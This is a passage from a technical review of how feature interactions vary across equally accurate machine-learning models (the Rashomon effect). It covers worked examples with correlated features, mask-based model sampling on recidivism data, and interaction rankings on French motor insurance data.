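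The models differ mainly where there are almost no data. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, the product is 4 and the additive model predicts 3.88. At this correlation, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 almost never occur together. There the product is −4, but the additive model still predicts 3.88. Partial dependence gives x₁ and x₂ opposite signs in half of the pairs it evaluates, but they have opposite signs in only 14% of the rows.

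Real outcomes also contain noise, which makes a small loss of accuracy easier to overlook. R² here is the share of the outcome's variance that the product model explains. The last column below gives the highest R² at which the additive model's error is within 5% of the product model's.

| ρ | Share of the product's variance that the additive model misses | Highest R² at which both models count as good |
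|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 11.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.26% | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.998 |

With independent features, the additive model qualifies as equally accurate only if the correct model explains almost none of the variance, but when the features have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, it qualifies even if the correct model explains 82%.

Models between and beyond these two also qualify. If the product has coefficient b and the additive terms are fitted as well as possible, the extra error is (1 − b)² times the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained. With a noise variance of 1 and a 5% tolerance, b can range from 0.78 to 1.22 if the features are independent. At ρ = 0.9, it can range from −0.58 to 2.58, so even the sign of the interaction can differ among models within the tolerance.

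A model with an interaction can also imitate a curved main effect. If the outcome is x₁² alone, the model 2ρx₁x₂ − ρ²x₂² plus a constant misses a share (1 − ρ²)² of the variance, or 3.6% at ρ = 0.9. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu warn about such spurious interactions, which arise when features correlated with x₁ help to reproduce its curved effect. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) similarly warns that a decision-tree rule involving several features may reflect only the main effects of correlated features.

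If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the data don't limit the size of their interaction. Adding k(x₁ − x₂)² to any model changes none of its predictions on the data, but adds an interaction of −2k·x₁x₂, for any k. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use the same construction for single features. Their model is x₁ − x₂, and the outcome is unrelated to either feature. The model predicts zero in every row with an error of 1, but shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ appears important.

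### What independent features and more data change

When the features are independent, partial dependence uses each combination of feature values as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the true function by at most ε. Averaging over the other features cannot increase the error, so each of the model's partial dependence surfaces differs from the true one by at most √ε in root mean square. Removing the main effects cannot increase this difference either, a step Gao and Sun use in their error bound. The interaction strength of any pair, defined as the square root of its energy, is therefore within √ε of the true strength in every such model. With ε = 0.05 and a true strength of 1, this again gives a range from 0.78 to 1.22.

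The bound guarantees only that strong interactions appear in every model within the tolerance. If the true strength is 0.2, some models within the same tolerance lack the interaction, even though the features are independent.

More data make small differences in error easier to detect. For the product and additive models with a noise variance of 1, the expected difference in test error reaches two standard errors at about 50 test rows if ρ = 0, 860 if ρ = 0.9 and 80,000 if ρ = 0.99. An analyst with enough rows can therefore justify a smaller tolerance ε. If the tolerance stays at 5%, the extra rows don't help exclude the additive model, because it still counts as good.

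### Regions with few rows

A region can also be nearly empty because one category is rare. If a region contains a share q of the rows, changing the best possible prediction there by d adds q·d² to the mean squared error. A model can therefore be off by √(ε/q) throughout the region and still have an error within ε of the minimum. For a region with one row in a thousand and ε = 0.01, that is about 3.2 units.

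Gao and Sun trained two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of a French motor insurance portfolio. In one model, the interaction between vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest of 36 pairs. About 62% of this interaction's energy came from new cars, for which the model had learned a separate correction in each region. The other model's corrections for new cars were about the same size but mostly in different regions, and it reproduced only 3% of the first model's pattern. Each model's training data contained between a few hundred and a few thousand new cars per region. A score that measures only strength could be similar for both models despite this disagreement.

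### Noise in the outcome

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect mainly to noise. Loan repayment is noisy because two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay, whereas a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. In Rudin's explanation, noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data. Users notice the overfitting and switch to a simpler class of models, a larger fraction of which are about equally good. The effect may be weaker for problems without noise.

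This explains why many models in the class look equally good, but a simpler class may also allow fewer kinds of interaction. The effect of noise also depends on how the tolerance ε is defined. Under squared error, noise adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so the set of models within the tolerance stays the same if ε is a fixed amount. If the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss, as in Dong and Rudin's definition, the set grows with the noise.

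*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of model on a noisy loan-default dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. A decision tree with seven leaves and an additive model with 11 features and no interaction terms each predict about 72% of cases correctly. The paper's statement that the trees "rely only on feature interactions" is too strong under the definition used here, because a tree also has main effects, and rules that combine features can partly cancel one another's interactions, as Friedman and Popescu note. The two models' outputs are also on different scales, since the additive model sums points and then converts them into a risk. Still, the comparison shows that 72% accuracy on these data is no evidence that a model needs interactions.

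### What the learning algorithm prefers

A training algorithm returns one of many good models, and its design affects which one. Friedman and Popescu use this to suppress spurious interactions. A decision tree normally splits on whichever feature improves the fit most. They multiply a feature's estimated improvement by a factor above 1 if the feature already appears higher on the same path, so the tree is less likely to bring in a correlated substitute. They advise using the largest factor that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data. The resulting model can have fewer interactions than one trained with a factor of 1 and be equally accurate.

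The interactions a model learns depend partly on its family. In the earlier experiment with noisy copies, pairs that contained a copy made the final list far more often with XGBoost than with neural networks. But when Gao and Sun lowered the minimum strength from 2% to 1% of the spread of the predictions, many more of these pairs appeared in the networks' lists as well. The two families therefore differ in how strong the substitute interactions are, and a list with a cutoff makes the weaker ones look absent.

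### Two examples from the literature

Li and colleagues motivate their work with the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0. They describe the two formulas for its roots as error-free models with different interactions:

(−b + √(b² − 4ac))/(2a) and (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/(2a).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.7 and c = 0.6, the plus formula gives −1 and the minus formula gives −6. If the recorded outcome is −1, the minus formula is off by 5. Each formula gives a different root of the quadratic exactly, and the two roots need not depend on the same features. For example, when a is close to zero, the plus formula is approximately −c/b and the minus formula is approximately −b/a.

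The two formulas in the example are equally accurate if either root counts as correct. If the loss is the square of ax² + bx + c at the model's answer x, both formulas have a loss of zero. But most prediction tasks compare the model's answer with one recorded outcome per row, so we can conclude little about them from the example.

In a more relevant experiment, in the appendix of the same paper, Li and colleagues drew 12,000 sets of coefficients between 0 and 1, trained a neural network to return both roots, and derived further models from it. In at least one derived model, a and b had a lower interaction score than a and c, although the exact solution gives scores of 21.3 for a and b and 1.4 for a and c. The derived models all had the same task, but they started from a network with a mean squared error of about 0.33, so the experiment compares imperfect models with one another and not with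 an error-free one.

Their other example compares a linear model with a network that passes the same weighted sum through a curved activation function. Both models can aim at the same outcome, which makes this a better case. Let the outcome be x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is almost straight near z = 0. The network (4/s)·[sigmoid(s(x₁ + x₂)) − ½] therefore approaches the linear model as s shrinks:

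| s | Prediction with one feature at 1 | Prediction with both at 1 | Interaction δ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 1.523 | −0.325 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 1.848 | −0.111 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.993 | −0.005 | 0.00001 |

The network always contains an interaction and the linear model never does, so this example shows that good models can differ in whether they contain one. But the interaction disappears as the difference in accuracy does, as the bound for independent features requires. The correlated product is stronger evidence, because its models differ by a large interaction while their errors are almost the same.

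### The tolerance, the loss and the model class

In the product example, the coefficient b can differ from 1 by up to an amount proportional to √ε, so quadrupling the tolerance ε only doubles the range of interactions in the Rashomon set.

The loss matters because it determines which changes are cheap. Suppose a classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome from two features, with 50 rows for each combination:

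| x₁, x₂ | Rows with outcome 1 | Best prediction | Alternative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The best classifier returns x₁, which has no interaction, and makes 54 errors. The alternative returns x₁x₂, for which δ is 1, and makes 56 errors, which is within 5% of the best. The two differ only in the third row, where both classes are almost equally likely. Dong and Rudin search for good decision trees by flipping predictions like this one, starting with those that add the fewest errors. If the models report probabilities and the loss penalises them smoothly, a small change in that row affects the interaction much less. Lowering its probability from 0.52 to 0.49 changes δ only from 0.28 to 0.31.

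Including a penalty on large coefficients in the loss also shrinks the set of good models. For example, at ρ = 0.9, a good model with a product coefficient of 2.58 needs coefficients of about −0.79 on both squares to compensate. A penalty would increase the loss for that combination.

How a larger model class changes the set of equally accurate models depends on the choice of reference model. Fisher and colleagues fix the reference in advance, so a larger class can only add models to the set. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) usually uses the model in the class that fits the training data best. A larger class may then contain a better reference, and models that used to qualify may no longer do so.

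Semenova and colleagues also measure the Rashomon ratio, the share of a model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. On 52 datasets, they tried decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. Beyond a certain size, larger classes no longer reduced the training error much, and the ratio fell. The ratio can fall because the class has grown, so a lower ratio does not mean that the good models have become more alike.

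When accuracy is judged against the best model in a class, the choice of class can determine whether the good models contain an interaction. In the product example, suppose ρ = 0.5, the noise variance is 1 and the tolerance is 5%. If the class contains only additive models, the best has an error of 1.45 and no good model has an interaction. If the class also allows a product term, the best error falls to 1, which excludes every additive model. All the good models then contain the interaction, with a coefficient between 0.67 and 1.33.

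## Searches across sets of equally accurate models

In the product example, we could calculate the interaction of every good model from a formula. No such formula exists for a neural network trained on real data, so researchers search for other models with nearly the same loss and score the interactions in each. Li and colleagues describe their 2024 paper as the first to do this.

### An interaction score built from losses

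The loss-based score from the previous section can be written in terms of φ(S), the increase in a model's loss from scrambling the features in S. For a pair, it is

φ(i, j) − φ(i) − φ(j).

Li and colleagues call the scores of one pair across all the good models a cloud.

Unlike the detectors described earlier, this score depends on the recorded outcomes as well as on the model. The connection is simple when the features are independent and the loss is squared error. Split both the model and the true function into their ANOVA terms. Scrambling a feature removes the covariance between prediction and outcome in every term that contains the feature, and this raises the loss by twice that covariance. Terms that contain both i and j count once in φ(i, j), but they also count once in φ(i) and once in φ(j). What remains is

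score = −2C,

where C is the covariance between the model's terms that contain both features and the same terms of the true function. For a perfect model, C is the variance V of those terms, which is the superset measure.

If the outcome is x₁x₂ and the features are independent standard normals, the pair scores −2 under a perfect model. It also scores −2 if the outcome is −x₁x₂, so the sign of the score does not show whether the features strengthen or weaken each other. If a model contains 0.2·x₃x₄ and the true function does not, that pair scores zero, although interaction energy would detect it. An auditor who wants to know everything the model does with race, including its mistakes, would therefore miss interactions like this one by using this score.

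Under other conditions, an additive model can have a non-zero score. One such condition is the use of root mean squared error (RMSE), with which Li and colleagues present their method. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, both features are independent with variance 1, and the model is perfect. Shuffling one feature gives an RMSE of √2 and shuffling both gives 2, so the score is 2 − 2√2 ≈ −0.83. Correlation between the features can also make the score non-zero under squared error. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the same model scores 3.6 when both columns are shuffled in the same order and 1.8 when they are shuffled separately.

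### Turning one network into many

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues start from one trained network and multiply its input features by a list of numbers called a mask, with one number per feature. A mask of ones leaves the network unchanged, and a zero removes a feature. Multiplying a feature by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying all its first-layer weights by 1.1, so a masked network is still a network with the same architecture.

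A greedy search finds the masks that keep the loss within ε of the original network's loss:

1. Start with a mask of ones and raise the entry for one feature by a fixed step.
2. Keep the new mask if the loss is still within the tolerance, then take another step.
3. If the loss is too high, discard the step and make the next one a tenth as long. Stop after five such reductions.
4. Return to ones and repeat the search downwards, then move on to the next feature.

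To study a pair, the method combines the masks found for its two features. Each mask alone could use up the whole tolerance, so the method divides the tolerance between them in nine ways, from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%. Each feature's mask entry can lie above or below 1, which gives four cases per division and 36 combinations per pair. Six features form 15 pairs, which require 540 evaluations and no retraining.

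Li and colleagues also argue that a mask can provide an alternative to any model in the Rashomon set. However, they derive only that some masked network has about the same loss as the other model, not that it computes a similar function. Masks rescale the inputs, so an additive model stays additive under every mask.

In the correlated product example from the previous section, the product coefficient of a good model can be anywhere from −0.58 to 2.58 when ρ = 0.9. A search that starts from the model x₁x₂ can only rescale the product. It cannot add the squared terms that would compensate for a large change, so it finds only coefficients from 0.86 to 1.14, less than a tenth of the full range. A search that starts from the additive model, which is also within the tolerance, finds no interaction.

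### Halo plots and swarm plots

A Halo plot shows how using two masks together changes the loss. Its circle marks combinations of masks whose separate loss increases add up to a fixed amount, such as 0.1. The curve shows the actual increase from using both masks in each combination. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the curve and the circle as interaction, reasoning that without interaction the actual increase should equal the sum of the separate ones.

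Their worked example is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with an increase of 0.01 from the first mask and 0.09 from the second. The first multiplier is then 0.95 or 1.05 and the second is 0.85 or 1.15. These numbers are correct when both features equal 1, for example. At that point, we can compare the function with an additive one, 2x₁ + 2x₂, for which the same masks cause the same separate increases:

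| Multipliers | Joint increase, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | Joint increase, 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| 0.95, 1.15 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| 1.05, 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 1.05, 1.15 | 0.166 | 0.160 |

Both curves depart from the circle by about the same amount, even though the second function has no interaction. This happens because two errors in the same direction add up before they are squared, while two in opposite directions partly cancel. Over a whole dataset, this effect averages out if the features are independent and have a mean of zero. Otherwise, a gap in a Halo plot isn't enough to show an interaction.

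A swarm plot is easier to read. Each row is a feature pair, and each point in the row is a model. A point's horizontal position shows the model's interaction score for that pair, and its colour shows the model's loss. A star marks the original network, and a vertical line marks the threshold above which a pair counts as interacting.

### A network that missed the true interactions

The synthetic test uses the mixed AND function. Ranking pairs by the trained network's weights identified the true pairs with an AUC of only 0.56. Li and colleagues took this network as the reference, searched for masks at five levels from 0.2ε to ε, and found that each pair's range crossed the threshold. They conclude that other models in the set can make up for interactions that the reference model did not preserve.

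But the four pairs in the Halo plots include x₀ and x₃, which never appear in the same AND in the formula. If their range also crosses the threshold, as every pair's does according to the text, then crossing the threshold does not separate true interactions from false ones. A useful test would be to rank all pairs by some property of their ranges, such as the end nearest to zero, and compute the AUC of that ranking. The paper reports no such AUC, so the experiment does not show that searching the set recovers the true interactions better than the single network did.

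### Recidivism scores under three sampling methods

The main real-data experiment predicts reoffending for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from age, race, prior offences, gender, juvenile crime and current charge. Li and colleagues use a neural network as the reference, set the tolerance ε to 0.05, and compare three ways of finding good models. The first is their greedy mask search. The second, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts a trained network's weights in directions that raise the loss. The third retrains the network from different random starting weights.

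| Pair | Greedy masks | Weight perturbation | Random seeds | Greedy width ÷ seed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race | −0.00089 to 0.00207 | −0.00026 to 0.00011 | −0.000008 to 0.000006 | 206 |
| Prior offences, gender | −0.00060 to 0.00253 | −0.00018 to 0.00019 | −0.000016 to 0.000025 | 77 |
| Prior offences, juvenile crime | −0.00680 to 0.00259 | −0.00019 to 0.00022 | −0.000021 to 0.000019 | 237 |
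| Gender, current charge | −0.01362 to 0.00371 | −0.00035 to 0.00021 | −0.000020 to 0.000016 | 479 |

The second and fourth rows have the smallest and largest ratios among all 15 pairs. The greedy ranges are also 8 to 34 times as wide as those from weight perturbation. Someone who only retrained the network would conclude that its interactions are very stable, while someone who used masks would conclude that they vary widely.

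The methods agree only moderately about which pairs vary most. Across the 15 pairs, the rank correlation of range widths is 0.57 between greedy masks and weight perturbation, and 0.41 between greedy masks and random seeds. Gender and juvenile crime have the sixth-widest range under greedy masks but the second-narrowest under weight perturbation. Correcting for a constant factor would therefore not make the three columns match.

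*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) found a similar dependence on the sampler, though it studied decisions rather than interactions. It counted the different allocations of a limited resource that a set of good models produces. In one setting, about 1,000 models trained on resampled data gave 994 different allocations. About the same number of models gave 55 when only the order of the training data changed, and 32 when the researchers perturbed the weights.

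### Would anyone train the masked models?

A masked network usually has a higher loss than the trained network it came from, because the search moves away from that network until the loss has risen by ε. Further training would probably reduce the loss again, whereas networks from different seeds have each finished training. The range across seeds therefore shows what a team is likely to see when it retrains its model. The greedy range shows how far someone could move the interactions by choosing a model for that purpose.

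There is some evidence that the masked models include strange ones. In a separate comparison with Dong and Rudin's method, Li and colleagues applied masks to a logistic model and measured model reliance, for which 1 means no reliance and a value below 1 means the model predicts better when the feature's values are scrambled. For gender, the masked models all had values between 0.900 and 0.986. For race, the average was 0.969. An analyst who noticed this would drop the feature or retrain the model. The original logistic model may be part of the problem, since Li and colleagues took it from Dong and Rudin's code and found that they could improve it.

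The swarm plot for the improved logistic model shows that the interaction scores for prior offences with juvenile crime and for prior offences with current charge can vary to a similar extent. Dong and Rudin had found that juvenile crime best compensates for a lower reliance on prior offences, and Li and colleagues add that interactions can also compensate for one another. But a plain logistic model adds up the effects of its features on the log-odds scale, and masking features doesn't change that. Its interaction scores can still differ from zero because the loss is not linear in the log-odds and because the features are correlated. One would have to rule out both causes before taking the scores as evidence that good models use different interactions.

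### How small the scores are

The interaction score is a difference between losses, so we can compare it directly with ε, the extra loss accepted as negligible, which is 0.05 here. The largest score for age and race, 0.00207, is about 4% of ε. Even the widest range of scores in the experiment, for gender and current charge, is only about a third of ε. The differences being studied are therefore mostly much smaller than the loss treated as negligible.

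A tolerance of 0.05 may also be very generous for this task. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome gives an RMSE of 0.5. If the loss is RMSE, a tolerance of 0.05 therefore admits this constant model whenever the reference model's error is above 0.45. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, a model with an error of 0.45 explains 19% of the variance. A constant model has no interactions, so every range of interaction strengths computed over such a set includes zero.

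Scrambling also introduces sampling error. With 7,214 rows, the standard error is 0.002 if the change in loss has a standard deviation of only 0.17 across rows. The recidivism table has no standard errors, and taking the minimum and maximum over many models tends to pick out the largest errors. Some of the greedy range could therefore be estimation error, although the much narrower seed ranges suggest this error is small for ordinary networks.

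### Does it matter that some model has the interaction?

Li and colleagues conclude from the synthetic test that some good model will always contain an interaction between certain features. For a flexible model class, this is true of nearly any pair of features and any dataset. For example, suppose two features are independent, have variance 1 and do not interact in the data. Adding their product to the best model with a coefficient of up to 0.22 still keeps the squared error within a tolerance of 0.05.

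The loss-based score avoids this under ideal conditions, because it gives zero to an interaction that the true function lacks. We can also work out its range. If the features are independent, the loss is squared error and the reference is the true function, the scores in the Rashomon set run from

−2V − 2√(Vε) to −2V + 2√(Vε),

provided the class is flexible enough to contain the extreme models. The range excludes zero only if V is greater than ε. In other words, every good model must contain some of the interaction when the interaction explains more variance than the analyst has agreed to overlook.

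In the recidivism experiment, all 15 ranges include zero under all three sampling methods. For every pair of features, including age and race, some good models have a positive score and others a negative one, so the ranges don't show that the data require any particular interaction. If one network's scores were this small, a report based on that network might not hold for another equally accurate one.

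The formula also helps interpret an experiment on battery materials. Li and colleagues trained networks on 360 compounds and, when predicting induced charge, found wide ranges for pairs that include the type of ion. They consider this plausible because the ions cause the charge. In the formula, the width of the range grows with √V, so strong interactions tend to have wide ranges. But a larger tolerance also widens the range, and only its position relative to zero shows whether a good model can omit the interaction.

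### Later samplers

Li later worked with Barnard and Deng on *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024), which requires a sampler to work with any model and loss and to avoid returning models whose explanations are identical. Their sampler perturbs one feature at a time, in steps that gradually use up the tolerance. It still obtains each new model by transforming the inputs of one reference model, so it cannot turn an additive reference model into one with an interaction.

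They first tested it on the quadratic equation, with a new dataset of 12,000 sets of coefficients and a tolerance of 0.1. They used a neural network, a random forest and a network trained on the equation itself instead of on recorded answers. The exact solution had these interaction scores:

| Coefficients | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | −11.04 | 0.30 |
| a and c | −0.22 | 0.12 |
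| b and c | −0.18 | 0.30 |

Li, Barnard and Deng report that the ranges from all three reference models contained the true scores. This is a useful check for a and b, whose score is far from zero. The other two scores are within two standard errors of zero even after 100 scramblings, so a range around zero would contain them even if the sampler worked poorly. The formula predicts a negative score for a and b in an exact model, and the sign does not make the interaction "negative", contrary to what the paper suggests.

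They then compared samplers on real data, including the recidivism data and FICO's credit data, with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.15. They scored each sampler by the total width of its ranges over all features or all pairs. TreeFARMS, which lists every sparse decision tree within the tolerance, had the widest total for single features, and their own sampler had the widest for pairs. On the recidivism data, TreeFARMS returned more than 20,000 trees at a tolerance of 0.1. The researchers could not include them all, so the comparison may understate TreeFARMS's total for pairs.

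Dong and Rudin's method sampled more models than the new sampler but did not consistently find wider ranges. The published version, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026), reports comparable or wider ranges with up to about 100 times fewer models than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS.

A sampler can produce wider ranges by finding good models that others miss, but also by including models that nobody would use or by measuring the scores with more noise, so wider ranges are not always better. The total width also does not show how many ranges exclude zero.

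The recidivism results for pairs need particular care because the researchers split age into overlapping yes-or-no features, such as under 23 and under 26. Anyone under 23 is also under 26, so these features are correlated, and correlation alone can produce a non-zero score. The 2024 paper concludes that people under 23 with two or three earlier offences have a higher risk. A change in loss cannot show this because it measures how much the predictions worsen, not whether they go up or down.

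### Additive models as members of the set

For some model classes, researchers can describe the good models without sampling them one by one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, do this for models of the form

g(E[y]) = ω₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here g is the output scale, such as log-odds, and each f is a step function of one feature. Once the step positions are fixed, the good models form a convex region in coefficient space, which an ellipsoid approximates. Optimising within the ellipsoid then gives each feature's smallest and largest importance.

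The importance results cover single features only, and no model in the set has an interaction on the scale g. If a larger class contains these additive models, and the best of them is within ε of the best flexible model, then some good models in that class have no interactions on that scale. The lower end of every pair's range of interaction strength is therefore zero, whatever a search among neural networks finds.

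In the same study, a pattern supported by few rows varied between models. One additive model of deaths in intensive care had a sharp drop at a certain level of blood oxygenation. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and 7,012 had a drop at the same place, while some of the others had a jump. Only three of the 24,508 patients had blood oxygenation in that interval. An interaction learned from so few rows could change direction just as easily. The 70% share is not the probability that the drop is real, because it counts all coefficients within the ellipsoid equally.

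### Partitions of factorial data

In a factorial dataset, each feature has a few levels, and each combination of levels is a cell with an average outcome. Venkateswaran, Sankar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustly Estimating Heterogeneity in Factorial Data Using Rashomon Partitions*, group cells with the same expected outcome into pools, and a complete grouping is a partition. For example, if two features are each 0 or 1 and the cells are pooled only by the second feature, the first has no effect at either level of the second.

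The rules limit which cells can share a pool, so that every partition has a sensible interpretation. Within these rules, the method lists every partition whose posterior probability is close to that of the best one. The posterior is higher for partitions that fit the data closely and lower for those with more pools. The analyst has to check the averages as well as the partition to tell whether two features interact, because four cells with four different averages may or may not be additive.

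Venkateswaran and McCormick's *Bayesian Rashomon Sets for Model Uncertainty* says that earlier methods either choose one best partition or sample from all of them, which can miss good partitions and include poorly supported ones. Listing only the good partitions avoids both problems, but the poorly supported ones may be so numerous that together they outweigh the good ones. For example, if ten good partitions have a weight of 2 each and a thousand others have a weight of 0.1 each, the good partitions have only a sixth of the total weight.

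*Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (Fan, Pan and McCormick, 2026) found such a problem in American health survey data. The outcome was the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that usually shorten with age. An analysis restricted to the 2,435 partitions in the Rashomon set suggested that telomeres were longer in Black men than in Black women, and that they lengthened with age among White people. Both findings are effects within one racial group, the kind of result that people report as an interaction.

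Fan and colleagues then used the set as a starting point for sampling the whole space of partitions, weighting each by its posterior probability. The surprising effects now looked like artifacts of the restricted set. Measured against a long conventional sampling run, the average error in the cell means fell from 0.734 to less than 0.001. This evidence is limited because the new estimate rests on 300 unevenly weighted samples, equivalent to about 39 equally weighted ones, and the conventional run is also an approximation. Still, a conclusion drawn from even a complete list of the best models may not hold across the wider model space.

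### Recent studies of single features only

Most recent work on sets of good models has not measured interactions. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches across several model classes and their settings, which would suit interactions because different classes learn different ones, but its importance scores cover only single features. On the recidivism data, the importance of having more than three prior offences ranged from zero to the highest of any feature, even among decision trees of one type.

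*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compares the models produced by two automated training packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. It studies "x-hacking", the practice of picking a model for its explanation instead of its performance. Feature importance varied more across H2O's models, so H2O users had more room to choose a convenient explanation. X-hacking would also work with interactions, but the study ranks only single features.

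*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also examines only single features. It trained pools of 100 networks, separately varying the starting weights, the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features, even though it often left fewer networks within the tolerance. The number of good models was therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differed. It is unknown whether this holds for interactions, but the same design would test it if each network were also scored for pairwise interactions.

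## Studies on insurance and credit data

Researchers can't tell whether a ranking of interactions from real data is correct, but they can compare rankings. Several groups have done this on a public dataset of 678,013 French motor insurance policies. The dataset's nine features, which form 36 pairs, are the vehicle's age, power, brand and fuel, the driver's age, the region, an area code, the population density, and the bonus-malus level, which rises after claims and falls in years without them.

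### Two lists of five pairs

Schelldorfer and Wüthrich named five interacting pairs of features in *Nesting classical actuarial models into neural networks* (2019), a tutorial for the Swiss Association of Actuaries (listed in Wüthrich, *Yes, we CANN!*, 2019). They used a combined actuarial neural network (CANN), which starts from a conventional pricing formula and adds a neural network that adjusts it (*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, 2023). If the formula is additive, any interaction in the CANN comes from the network.

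In *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, Havrylenko and Heger trained their own CANN on the same data and ranked its interactions with Neural Interaction Detection (NID). As a comparison, they trained boosted decision trees on top of the same additive formula and computed the H-statistics of that ensemble. They quote Schelldorfer and Wüthrich's five pairs without scores, so we can compare only which pairs are on that list.

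| Pair | On the 2019 list | NID rank in the CANN | H-statistic in the boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age × fuel | yes | 2 | 0.344 |
| Driver age × bonus-malus | yes | 9 | 0.166 |
| Vehicle age × brand | yes | 7 | 0 |
| Vehicle power × vehicle age | yes | 22 | 0 |
| Vehicle power × brand | yes | 26 | 0 |
| Driver age × region | no | 15 | 0.273 |
| Bonus-malus × brand | no | 6 | 0.100 |
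| Vehicle age × bonus-malus | no | 1 | 0.073 |

Apart from rounding error, the boosted model has a non-zero H-statistic for only five pairs, and two of them are on the 2019 list. Two lists of five pairs drawn at random from the 36 would share at least two pairs about 13% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence that the studies found the same interactions.

The last two columns use different models and different detectors, so the cause of most of the differences between them is unclear. Havrylenko and Heger could have narrowed down the cause by also computing the H-statistic on the CANN.

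For vehicle age × brand, however, the models must have learned different things. An H-statistic of zero means that the interaction energy is also zero. Gao and Sun also trained boosted trees on these data, and in their models this pair has the highest energy of all 36.

The boosted model and the CANN were not equally accurate either. On test data, the boosted model had the lowest Poisson deviance, a standard loss for claim counts, at 0.3431, compared with 0.3636 for the CANN and 0.3749 for the additive formula. But the CANN did better on a measure that groups policies by how far a model departs from the formula and compares predicted with observed claim rates in each group.

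### Choosing the next interaction to add

Insurers usually want to know which interaction to add to their existing formula. Havrylenko and Heger added each of the CANN's ten highest-ranked pairs separately. All ten extended formulas had the same test deviance to four decimal places, 0.3696. The improvement was so uniform that it probably came mostly from something the ten refits had in common rather than from the interactions.

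The choice then depended on how heavily a criterion penalises extra coefficients. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per coefficient and favoured bonus-malus × region, which needs more than 20 coefficients. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds about 13 points per coefficient on a dataset of this size and favoured vehicle age × fuel, which needs few coefficients because fuel has only two values.

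Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, freeze an additive model made of smooth curves, train one interaction term per pair of features on top of it, and rank the pairs by how much each term lowers the test loss. Bonus-malus × brand came first and bonus-malus × region second. When they added bonus-malus × brand to the model and repeated the search, driver age × bonus-malus came first. A pair's score in this method therefore depends on which interactions the model already contains.

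They also computed H² on a fully fitted model and found similar top-ranked pairs, in a different order. They attribute this to a difference in what the two methods measure, since H² describes a finished model while their measure identifies the best addition to an additive one. The comparison also uses different fitted models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how each method defines an interaction.

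Their accuracy results show how little evidence predictive performance provides about interactions in these data:

| Model | Test loss, in hundredths | Above the best |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 25.445 | 7.5% |
| Additive formula | 24.102 | 1.8% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 23.956 | 1.2% |
| Ten plain neural networks, averaged | 23.783 | 0.5% |
| Ten pairwise interaction networks, averaged | 23.667 | 0% |

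Under the 5% tolerance used in earlier examples, both additive models would count as equally good, so the Rashomon set would include models with no interactions on the log scale. A 10% tolerance would even include the model that ignores every feature. The percentages are small because claims are rare and depend largely on chance.

### How the replication test works

Gao and Sun test whether an interaction appears again when the same algorithm learns from different policies. Their procedure is:

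1. Set aside a fifth of the policies to measure accuracy, and divide the rest into three equal parts.
2. Train a "discovery" model on one part. Compute its partial dependence surface for every pair and remove the main effects, which leaves a residual table.
3. Train a "confirmation" model on another part with the same algorithm. Compute its residual tables using policies from the remaining part.
4. For each pair, compare the two tables cell by cell.
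5. Keep the pairs whose pattern the confirmation model reproduces strongly enough, after a correction for multiple tests.

The comparison gives a replication ratio,

θ = Σ w·r_D·r_C / Σ w·r_D²,

where r_D and r_C are the residuals of the discovery and confirmation models in a cell, and w is the cell's weight. The ratio is 1 if the tables are identical, 0.5 if the confirmation table has the same pattern at half the size, and negative if the pattern is reversed.

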